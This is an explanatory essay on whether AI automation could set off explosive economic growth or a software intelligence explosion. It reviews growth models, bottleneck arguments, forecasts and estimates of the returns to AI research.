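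Output figures add more guesswork. Hanson took his from the economist Brad De Long, who had observed a linear relation between population growth and income per person from about 1850 to 1950. De Long used this relation to estimate incomes in earlier centuries for which he had population figures but no output figures. This may be reasonable if people lived near subsistence, but it means the output series is partly derived from population figures, so a hyperbola that fits both series does not provide two independent pieces of evidence.

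The population estimates disagree too. Von Foerster's formula, which fitted his 24 estimates with a typical error of 7 percent, gives about 95 million people for the year 1. Kremer's series gives 170 million for the same year. How well the hyperbola fits the ancient world therefore depends on whose estimates the forecaster chooses.

Kremer's own figures, which Equitable Growth reproduces, allow a rough test of his model. If growth is proportional to population, it should rise in every period.

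| Period | Population at the start | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 million | 0.03% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 million | 0.12% |
| 1–1000 | 170 million | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 million | 0.09% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 million | 0.21% |
| 1750–1850 | 720 million | 0.51% |
| 1850–1900 | 1.2 billion | 0.81% |
| 1900–1950 | 1.8 billion | 0.66% |

Growth rises much as the model predicts from 1000 to 1900, but not before then. In the first thousand years AD, the population was on average more than twice as large as in the previous thousand years, but it grew only about a third as fast. Birchenall similarly notes that an observer in 200 BC could have extrapolated the growth of the farming era and expected the population to reach today's size by the year 1000.

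Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, made the most detailed case against the smooth hyperbola in his 2020 paper *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He argued that the estimates for the distant past are too unreliable to show a steady acceleration, and that most of the clear evidence comes from the few centuries around the Industrial Revolution. A few one-off transitions, such as the beginning of farming and the beginning of industry, could explain the record equally well. If so, we can infer little from the Industrial Revolution about whether another speed-up is due.

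Two studies suggest that population growth has followed a hyperbola for only a few centuries. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko fitted data from 10,000 BC to 2023. He found that population at first grew exponentially, at a rate that would double it about every 2,100 years, then gradually faster than that. It followed a hyperbola only from about 1700, and that curve would reach infinity in 2030. Ediev finds that von Foerster's curve, also a hyperbola, fits extremely well from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century.

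Defenders of a single process can reply that a random process like Roodman's allows for bad centuries, and that the first millennium had several, with epidemics and the collapse of large empires. The ancient figures are also too poor to prove either that growth slowed or that it rose smoothly. And calling farming and industry one-off events does not explain why both made growth faster, or why industry followed farming so much sooner than farming had followed the first humans.

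Kremer's feedback could have hastened the jumps without making growth rise smoothly between them, because more people are likely to make any invention sooner, including the rare ones that transform an economy. The record does not rule this out. But if growth worked this way, no one could calculate a date for infinity by fitting a curve.

### Growth since 1800

The disagreement about ancient figures hardly affects the comparison of growth before and after 1800. According to Our World in Data, population grew an average of 0.04 percent a year between 10,000 BC and 1700, and it has grown eightfold since 1800. Even if the estimate for 10,000 BC were wrong by a factor of ten, the average rate before 1700 would change by only about 0.02 percentage points.

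World output sped up even more, because people became richer as well as more numerous. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that it grew by about 0.2 percent a year between 1000 and 1820, 0.9 percent until 1870, and 2.1 percent from 1870 to 1913. Growth slipped to 1.9 percent in the era of the two world wars and the Depression, then reached 4.9 percent between 1950 and 1973, the fastest sustained growth the world economy has had.

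World economic growth has not accelerated since the boom after 1950. Maddison's estimate for 1973 to 1998 is 3.0 percent a year, and growth in the first two decades of this century was between 3 and 4 percent, depending on how economists compare prices in different countries. Some slowdown was likely, because the boom came partly from recovery after the war and partly from poorer countries adopting methods that richer ones already used. Slower population growth also reduced total growth. But growth is now below its post-war peak, and it would be well above that peak if the hyperbola had continued.

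Growth has held up as well as it has partly because a rising share of people work in research. This can offset slower population growth for a long time, but not forever, because the share cannot exceed the whole workforce. To restart Kremer's feedback, extra output would have to produce extra researchers in some other way, for example by paying for machines that do research.

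## Could automation set off a new era of economic growth?

Automation could set off a new era of growth if machines could replace people in nearly all kinds of work. Economies could then use their output to build machines that serve as additional workers and researchers, which would restart the feedback that Kremer described for populations. Many economists who doubt the forecast accept this mechanism, but they expect some essential tasks to remain hard to automate for decades and hold back the rest of the economy.

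Forecasters usually call growth "explosive" once world output rises by 30 percent a year, about ten times its recent pace and fast enough to double the economy every 2.6 years. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), two long reviews of the question, both use this threshold, according to an article for the Foundation for American Innovation.

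### When machines supply the labour

A common way to write an economy's output is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1 − α),

where K is capital, such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is technology. The exponent α is roughly capital's share of income. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, put labour's share at 60 percent, which makes α about 0.4.

If the number of workers stays fixed, doubling the capital raises output by only 32 percent, and multiplying it by a hundred raises output about sixfold, because each worker can only use so much equipment. Wear and tear, however, rises in proportion to the capital. A country that invests a constant share of its output eventually spends all of that investment on replacing worn-out equipment, and growth stops unless technology improves.

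If machines can do everything that workers do, a second set of machines is also a second workforce. Doubling the capital then doubles output, so that

Y = aK,

where a is the yearly output of one unit of capital. Economists call this the AK model, and it is a standard case in the literature that Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, survey. Capital now grows at the rate sa − d, where s is the share of output that people invest and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. This rate does not fall as capital accumulates.

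However, machine labour alone would not necessarily make growth explosive. Suppose the capital stock is worth three years of output, people invest a quarter of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Growth is then 3.3 percent a year, close to the world economy's current rate. For growth to reach 30 percent a year with the same investment rate, capital would have to produce 1.4 times its own value every year, repaying its cost in under nine months. A $40,000 machine that replaced a worker earning $60,000 would do that, at least until such machines became common enough to push wages down.

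Jafari and colleagues find that reinvested returns can drive capital to infinity in finite time only if those returns rise more than in proportion to the capital. In the AK model they rise exactly in proportion, so reinvestment doesn't lead to infinite output in finite time either.

### What makes growth explode

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out what else a growth explosion requires and distinguish a growth rate that rises without limit from output that becomes infinite within a finite time.

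If machines do all the production and technology improves at a steady rate independently of the economy, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date. If technology makes each unit of capital in the example above 2 percent more productive every year, growth starts at about 5 percent a year and reaches 30 percent after about 70 years.

Infinite output requires machines to do research as well. Suppose research effort rises in proportion to capital. In Jones's equation, with λ set to 1, the growth rate of technology is then proportional to K/A^β, where β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Better technology also raises output, and so pays for more capital. If people invest a constant share of output, capital eventually settles in proportion to A^(1/(1 − α)), much as population followed technology in Kremer's model. The growth rate of technology is therefore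 proportional to

A^(1/(1 − α) − β).

It keeps rising, and output becomes infinite in finite time, if β is below 1/(1 − α).

| Capital's exponent α | Output becomes infinite if β is below |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 1 | any value |

Bloom and colleagues' main estimate of β for the American economy was 3.1, compared with 2.5 in their appendix. At either value, machines would not cause an explosion if they did all the research but no more of the production than now. But if they also took over half of labour's part in production, α would rise to 0.7 and the limit on β to 3.3, so both estimates would meet the condition for an explosion. Aghion and his co-authors likewise found that a singularity does not require machines to do everything.

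The infinity depends on improvements taking effect at once. By Ord's theorem on generation times, it could not occur if research and construction take a minimum amount of time, though the acceleration before it might. The infinity also depends on people continuing to invest as they get richer. One reviewer in The Unjournal's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a set of published evaluations of the paper, thought the paper should have treated saving decisions more fully.

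The most doubtful assumption is in the production function, which lets plenty of one input make up for a shortage of another. It implies that an economy with enough machines could produce any amount of output with a single worker.

### The tasks that resist automation

Aghion and his co-authors also considered an economy in which tasks are hard to substitute for one another. They drew on economist William Baumol's observation that activities with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of spending. By contrast, machines made food cheap, so people now spend a small share of their income on it, and further progress in farming adds little to total growth. In such an economy, the essential tasks that improve slowly eventually limit overall growth.

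Suppose workers spend 90 percent of their time on tasks that machines begin to do for free. The remaining tasks are essential and don't speed up. If everyone moves to those tasks, ten times as many people do them, and output rises tenfold. It can't rise further, however good the machines become at the automated tasks. If the displaced workers can't do the remaining work, output may not rise at all.

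Cunningham (2025) gives the general formula for this case. If a share s of the work becomes b times faster, output is multiplied by 1/((1 − s) + s/b). Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate the limit on how much extra processors can speed up a program.

The answer changes if people can substitute between tasks. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily they switch to tasks that have become cheaper, and it is zero if they need all tasks in fixed proportions. Cunningham's more general formula gives the following increases in output when 90 percent of the work speeds up.

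| Speed-up | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 6.8 times | 7.9 times | 9.1 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 61 times | 501 times | 900 times |
| Tasks become free | 10 times | 100 times | no limit | no limit |

The elasticity determines the outcome of an enormous speed-up but hardly matters for a modest one, so forecasters can learn little from modest speed-ups about what would happen if most work became almost free.

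An opinion article, The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), makes a simpler version of the argument. It predicts that AI will have little effect on care, construction and hospitality. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20 percent of the American and British economies, so doubling productivity there would raise total output by "only 20 percent". Cunningham's formula gives a smaller gain of 11 to 15 percent for an elasticity between 0 and 1. But a 20 percent gain spread over a decade would add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, nearly doubling the present American rate of about 2 percent.

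A bottleneck limits how far output can rise but does not by itself limit how fast it rises. A tenfold rise means growth of 26 percent a year if it takes ten years, 8 percent if it takes thirty, and 2.3 percent if it takes a century. The bottleneck argument therefore rules out a decade of very fast growth only if automation also spreads slowly.

Charles Jones thinks automation will probably set off a new era of economic growth. His summer 2026 article, *AI and Our Economic Future*, accepts that AI capabilities will keep growing very rapidly, but Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, takes it to imply a modest effect on total growth for a decade or two. Jones calls the slow tasks that hold back growth "weak links" and compares them to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. According to Money.it's *Perché l'impatto dell'AI sulla crescita economica sarà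 molto limitato?*, he observes that a desk today holds about 100 million times the computing power available in the early 1970s, while its owner is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, even as electricity, antibiotics and the internet were introduced.

Those technologies automated some tasks and left people to do the rest. A machine that could do any task would remove the weak links, so the historical record is a less reliable guide to its effects. Jones thinks growth might exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automated nearly all the weak links, according to 冷眸's Chinese translation of his article, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026). According to a note in the translation, he took leave from Stanford after finishing the article to work for the AI company Anthropic.

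Jones and Christopher Tonetti had estimated the delay in a paper earlier that year. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that they found AI raises output by 4 percent by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. Coey attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes weak links.

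### Quiggin's elasticity argument

The Australian economist John Quiggin had asked a similar question about computing two decades earlier. In *Elasticity and progress* (Quiggin, 2005), he argued that the economic effect of Moore's law depends on the price elasticity of demand for computation, which is how much more of it people buy when its price falls. He developed the idea in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q, 2005) and *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), a review of Kurzweil's book.

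If the elasticity is below 1, people buy more computing as it gets cheaper but spend less on it in total. Computers then do mostly what they already do, at almost no cost, and their contribution to growth falls to zero. If the elasticity is above 1, spending on computing rises. Digital methods spread through more of the economy, and those parts start to improve at the pace of Moore's law. Growth stays steady only if the elasticity is very close to 1, a condition Quiggin called a knife-edge.

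Suppose that computing accounts for 2 percent of all spending, its price halves every two years for twenty years, and total spending stays the same. Computing then improves by 41 percent a year, and its yearly contribution to growth is that rate multiplied by its share of spending.

| Elasticity of demand | Share of spending after 20 years | Contribution to growth in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06% | 0.03 points |
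| 0.9 | 1% | 0.4 points |
| 1 | 2% | 0.8 points |
| 1.1 | 4% | 1.7 points |
| 1.5 | 64% | 26 points |

Growth can stay roughly steady for decades if the elasticity is only slightly above or below 1, so steady growth since the 1980s does not require an elasticity of exactly 1. Quiggin judged that it was "a bit greater than one, but not a lot", because IT's share of investment had grown while the part of the economy that IT mainly drove was still small. He suggested that it might stay near 1 because, in problems like weather forecasting, each further improvement of the same size multiplies the computing needed.

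Quiggin's example of the fast case was communications, where he put progress at 70 percent a year after about 1990, as homes moved from 2,400-baud modems to megabit broadband in 15 years. That change is closer to 50 percent a year if broadband means one megabit per second, but a whole economy growing at either rate would be unlike anything on record. Quiggin was not convinced that a singularity was near, but unlike most of Kurzweil's critics, he refused to rule out very fast growth and thought even a small chance of it was worth planning for. He republished the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), saying it already contained the analysis needed for the current debate about AI.

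Hanson's recent doubts also concern demand. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that a nation could not get rich by selling mathematical advice, because the world wants too little of it. He also thinks that if AI had made programmers much more productive, their total pay should have risen, and it has not noticeably done so. This reasoning holds only if demand for software is elastic. If demand is inelastic, better tools would reduce total spending on programmers, and flat pay would be compatible with a large gain in productivity.

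### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus, who had measured two centuries of progress in computing, tested such arguments in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). On the demand side, he asked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods made cheaper by information technology. On the supply side, he asked whether information technology could replace ordinary labour and capital. If it can do so easily enough, computers and software should make up a growing share of all capital, capital should take a growing share of income, and productivity growth should speed up.

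Most of the tests failed. In particular, productivity growth was not accelerating. Two tests passed because information technology's share of total capital and capital's share of income had both risen, but the increases were slow. Nordhaus extrapolated them and concluded that a singularity was not near, since the economy would need roughly another century or more to reach one.

The tests are valuable because they can detect changes that should come before very fast growth. But the dates depend on past trends continuing, and Nordhaus's data come from a period when computers replaced people in a narrow range of tasks. If AI suddenly widened that range, the shares could start rising much faster. His results are good evidence against the claim that a singularity was under way by the 2010s, but weaker evidence about the 2030s.

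### Resources, regulation and demand

Erdil and Besiroglu gave three reasons to expect explosive growth from AI that could replace human labour broadly. An AI workforce would grow along with investment, it could grow very quickly, and automating many tasks quickly would itself raise output sharply. Besiroglu explains the role of increasing returns to scale in Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*. Doubling both workers and equipment about doubles what can be produced from existing ideas. The larger workforce also produces more new ideas, which everyone can use, so output more than doubles.

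These assumptions are fairly conventional. Matt Clancy, an economist, argued the sceptical side against Besiroglu in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*. In *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, which introduces the debate, he acknowledged that "pretty mainstream" growth models imply much faster growth once AI can do any mental work. The objections are mostly about what the models leave out.

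Machines need land, energy and minerals, and investment can't create more land. If the fixed inputs have an exponent of 0.05 in the production function, a thousandfold increase in machines still raises output about 700-fold. But if they are essential and hard to replace, they form a bottleneck. The historian Ian Morris, quoted in the article for the Foundation for American Innovation, doubts that the resources exist for even another century of growth at 3.5 percent, which would make the economy about 30 times larger. Sunlight delivers several thousand times as much energy as people now use, so energy need not run out in an economy of that size. At 30 percent a year, though, an economy grows a thousandfold in 26 years. Physical limits therefore allow explosive growth for a few decades at most, unless output comes to need far less energy.

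Regulation could slow growth much earlier. In an interview with Epoch AI, the economist Luis Garicano said that AI may suggest many new drugs, but a drug helps nobody until regulators approve it and doctors learn to use it. He thinks people in Silicon Valley generalise too readily from programming, where such obstacles are unusually weak. The usual reply, which Vinge made about bans, is that whoever holds back falls behind. If a region with 1 percent of world output grew at 30 percent a year while everyone else grew at 3 percent, it would match the rest of the world combined in about 20 years. Governments would notice long before then, but they might either copy the region or try to stop it. Erdil and Besiroglu found most of the nine objections they examined unlikely to be decisive, but they left open how strongly regulation and physical bottlenecks would limit growth. They concluded that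 explosive growth was plausible but that high confidence in it was unwarranted.

One worry about demand is that machines will take people's jobs and nobody will be able to afford what the machines make. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, examines this in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* and notes that every forecast in a large collection kept by Tom Cunningham is positive. Income that workers lose goes to the owners of the machines, who can spend it or invest it in more machines. Income could therefore become extremely unequal without total demand collapsing.

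In the other, people grow rich and want things that machines cannot provide. In *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas describes a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human took part. Patel objected that this sector might be small beside an economy of machines that build factories and do research. The outcome depends on who does the spending. The slow productivity growth of live ballet and human carers will hold back overall growth if most income goes on them, but not if most goes on new machines.

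### Feedback between sectors

Growth can explode even without strong feedback in any one sector. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model research as a network in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, so whether growth explodes depends on the combined strength of all the feedback loops.

A simplified case with two sectors shows why this matters. Let S be the efficiency of AI software and H the power of the hardware it runs on. The amount of machine research is proportional to S × H, because better software and more powerful hardware each allow more of it. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 1.5 in both sectors.

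If only software improves, its growth rate is proportional to S/S^1.5, where S is the size of the software, so every doubling of S cuts the growth rate by 29 percent and progress gradually slows. The same happens if only hardware improves. If both improve together, each at size x, the growth rate is proportional to x²/x^1.5. Every doubling of x then raises the growth rate by 41 percent, and in the model both reach infinity in finite time.

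An estimate for a single industry can miss an explosion in growth that arises from several industries together. But the links between industries also spread bottlenecks. New chips require factories and specialised machine tools, so hardware cannot keep up with software that improves overnight.

### What the models say should appear first

In models where AI replaces labour, investment and the division of income should change before total output does. Companies have to build the machines first, and output grows rapidly only once the machines do a large share of the work.

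Korinek and colleagues estimate AI's economic effects in three scenarios for 2026 to 2030. Under modest change, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth reaches 15 percent a year. Workers' share of income drops by a quarter, to 45 percent, and almost a fifth of cognitive workers have no job. The extreme scenario implies that growth can be very fast without full automation if the change is quick enough.

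Investment is the clearest sign so far that automation could set off a new era of growth. The Korea Times puts spending on the AI build-out at $2.4 trillion. Wachter and Wachter infer from investment data that long-run growth will average about 7 percent a year, with substantial risk. Their forecast reflects what investors appear to expect, and the Korea Times article regards the same spending as a bubble. For contrast, Wachter and Wachter cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise total factor productivity by only about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

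American output is still growing at about 2 percent a year, with no sign of a take-off. According to *AI's phony war?* from Faster, Please!, the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both project annual growth of less than 2 percent over the next decade, and Goldman Sachs projects just over 2 percent.

The economist Justin Wolfers says in Platypus Economics' *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* that there may be hints of a rise in productivity, though the data are very noisy. He adds that general productivity gains took about 20 years to appear after the arrival of personal computers, and about 60 in the Industrial Revolution. Weak productivity figures today are therefore consistent with AI's effects being either delayed or small.

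Forecasts range from almost no effect on growth to an economy that doubles every year. Ezra Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI specialists, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and the public. Even if AI advanced rapidly, only AI industry insiders expected growth above 4 percent a year, Klement reports in *How fast is AI going to develop?*. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that technologists and economists may differ less in their beliefs about AI than in their starting assumptions.

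In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economist Ben Moll and Imas (2026) agree with the technologists that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. But they call economic growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years, and consider 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline. That would still be more than twice the current American rate.

| Forecast | Growth per year |
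|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office and Federal Reserve | under 2% |
| Moll and Imas, baseline for the next 10–15 years | 4–5% |
| Wachter and Wachter, long-run average | about 7% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–15% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario for 2030 | 15% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI | 30% or more |
| Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic | 100% |

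Moll has also bet money on his view. According to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho put up $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if American output per person, after inflation, rises by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. The rise is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not be enough. At these odds, the bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20 percent.

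Output per person may be a poor measure of the change both sides have in mind. Official figures weight the growth of each product by its share of spending. If AI makes a service almost free and people then spend little on it, later improvements in it barely raise measured growth, as in Quiggin's slow case. The economist Philip Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that output per person tracks prosperity well between countries, and within one country over time, but is a weak guide to which of two possible technological futures would be better. Medicine and science could therefore be transformed while measured growth stayed ordinary, and MacAskill's side would lose the bet.

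## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI systems now write much of the code for their successors, and AI capabilities have improved faster since 2024 than before. But companies have also spent far more on chips and staff, so the faster progress does not show that the feedback Vinge expected has taken hold. One recent attempt to measure this feedback suggests that it is getting stronger but is still too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself.

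### When AI supplies the researchers

If AI systems do all the research on AI software, the workforce in Jones's equation is the amount of computing, C, multiplied by the software's efficiency, A. Ord puts this in place of the number of researchers:

A′ = δ(CA)^λ × A^(1 − β) = δC^λ × A^(1 + λ − β).

Here λ still accounts for duplicated work and β for ideas becoming harder to find. With a fixed amount of computing, growth is faster than exponential only if λ is larger than β. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^(λ − β). If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the growth rate rises by 15 percent per doubling, and if the two values are swapped, it falls by 13 percent. In this model, growth therefore slows even when research is completely automated if ideas get harder to find quickly enough.

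*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the condition with a simple example. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency. Each doubling lets the chips run twice as many researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency becomes infinite after 8 months. Growth is exactly exponential if each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last.

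Most published estimates are of the ratio λ/β, known as the returns to research, which is above 1 when λ is larger than β. It is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the returns are 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before. Software would still improve about 30-fold in the first ten months, even as progress slowed. With returns of 3, each doubling would take 37 percent less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three months unless the software approached some physical limit first.

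### How quickly does AI research get harder?

Estimates of the returns to research effort fall on both sides of 1. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reviews ways to estimate them. The simplest method divides the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of the research effort. More complex methods treat progress as partly random, which suits software that improves in jumps. For example, the chess program Stockfish became much more efficient in 2020, when its developers added neural networks.

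Measuring research effort is harder than choosing a statistical method. For a chess program, a researcher could count the people who work on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, so it produces a lower estimate of the returns to research. Erdil and colleagues warn that in many cases no measure of effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference.

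Eth and Davidson collected the following estimates, most of them by Epoch AI.

| Field | Returns to research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

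The last figure is the least reliable. It comes from comparing a typical improvement of 28 percent a year with growth of about 7 percent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson give most weight to image recognition, the closest of these fields to today's leading AI systems. They then raise the estimate to a best guess of 1 to 4, because it leaves out later improvements such as fine-tuning and does not fully count new abilities. Finally, they lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past software progress happened while computing was growing quickly. These adjustments are rough judgements, and they are large enough to decide whether the result is above or below 1.

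*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives a separate estimate for language models, based on the number of published papers, with a central figure also above 1. But a count of language papers leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses shortcuts between layers that were largely inspired by work on computer vision.

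They therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's spending and staff from 2022 to 2025. Computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models tripled each year. If computing counts for two thirds of research effort, in line with its share of the cost, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year and the returns are slightly below 1. This method leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly than company research, so including it would raise the returns.

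### Can research speed up without more chips?

AI systems that do research need computing power both to run and to carry out experiments. If the number of chips is fixed, better software lets more of these systems run but doesn't add computing power for their experiments. Ho and Whitfill assume that extra researchers can partly make up for scarce computing. With computing counted as two thirds of research effort, growth then accelerates only if the returns to research exceed 3 instead of 1, and none of their central estimates is that high. If extra researchers could not make up for the shortage at all, an explosion would be impossible whatever the returns.

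Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software also reduces the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. AI researchers could also catch errors before an experiment starts and stop unpromising experiments early. Small experiments may be enough for many purposes, since OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth as much computation.

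The reply works only if methods that succeed in small experiments also succeed in large ones, and if small experiments can reveal the best methods. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that training efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest systems but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. Some advances may therefore help only companies with enough computing power to use them. In an extreme case, AI researchers could invent a far better training method and gain almost nothing from it until a company built a larger data centre.

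Training the largest systems also takes months, which sets a minimum generation time, and Ord's theorem rules out infinite growth unless that minimum keeps shrinking. Eth and Davidson note that developers can use efficiency gains to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, for example, they could train a system with ten times as much effective computing in a third of the time. They conclude that training would probably delay an explosion, not prevent it. But the equation has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Ho and Whitfill say that even infinitely many copies of a brilliant researcher could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish.

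In practice, the stock of chips will grow, because better AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more computing. This second feedback loop is slower, since factories and data centres take time to build, and it can meet political resistance. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

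In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a simulation to estimate the chance that progress would keep accelerating after full automation, and put it at about 60 percent. They also gave a 60 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and a 20 percent chance that at least ten years would. A reader of the paper's LessWrong version objected that half the inputs to one key estimate were guesses by five employees of AI companies, and worried that the formal presentation would make the numbers look better founded than they are. That warning seems fair, because a simulation cannot make its inputs more reliable, but the probabilities are still a useful summary of what Davidson and Houlden believe.

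### Does more intelligence build more intelligence?

So far, the models have increased the number of AI researchers, whereas Good's argument was about increasing their intelligence. The difference matters because infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably change little, as Ho and Whitfill observe.

The philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing premise in a 2010 paper on the singularity. His "proportionality thesis" holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true and people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build another at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 73 generations, the machines would be about a thousand times as intelligent as people. If each percentage gain were instead half the previous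 one, the machines would never be more than about 21 percent more intelligent than people.

Even if the thesis is true, it can't be used to predict dates. At six months per generation, the 73 generations would take more than 36 years, and the thesis doesn't require generations to get shorter. Chalmers thought denying the thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument for an intelligence explosion. Two years later he expressed mild disappointment that none of the 27 authors who commented on his paper in a special journal issue had concentrated on the thesis.

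Thorstad (2024) takes up that challenge in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. Chalmers has in mind a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, so rapid growth would have to continue over several orders of magnitude. Even if machine intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Thorstad thinks the claim that rapid growth would last that long is implausible enough at the outset to need very strong evidence.

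Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that ideas become harder to find. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent on research, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. He sees no sign that computing is an exception, since Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell 18-fold while Moore's law continued.

But chips are a poor example for his purpose. Research effort doubled about four times while chip density doubled more than 20 times. Each doubling of effort therefore yielded about five doublings of density, far above the threshold of one. If chips had been able to do all the research on better chips, without other bottlenecks, this record would imply accelerating growth. Whether an explosion follows depends on how fast research productivity falls compared with how fast the machine workforce grows.

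Thorstad also argues that better hardware brings disappointing gains in intelligence. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper cites a finding that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, yet nobody would call today's computers 33 million times as intelligent as those of 1972.

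He is right that transistor counts do not measure intelligence. The linear gains are weaker evidence, because a gain that is linear on one scale, such as chess ratings, can be exponential on another. The proportionality thesis has the same problem, since "10 percent more intelligent" has no clear meaning without an agreed unit.

Chalmers supports the thesis with what Thorstad calls the observational argument. The difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was small on the scale of possible minds, yet Turing's work led to the computer. The example shows that a small difference in ability can matter a great deal, but it comes from a time when the most important ideas in computer science were still undiscovered. Someone with Turing's gifts might achieve much less in a mature field.

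Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is reasonable for the claim that intelligence will grow a thousandfold or more. The claim that progress will accelerate for a few years requires much less evidence. Researchers can also investigate it without a unit for measuring intelligence, by asking how much each new AI system shortens the work of building the next.

### What the capability measures show

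The Epoch Capabilities Index, one of two measures of AI ability that cover enough years to show a change of pace, combines results from many tests into a single score. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. A later analysis, with data up to September 2026, found a pace of about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the pace increased and then held roughly steady.

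AI systems doing research are unlikely to have caused the step. It began about ten months before Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets its AI system Claude work on programs with little supervision. Ho and Whitfill suggest that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped up progress in software. People developed those models with far less help from AI than they have now.

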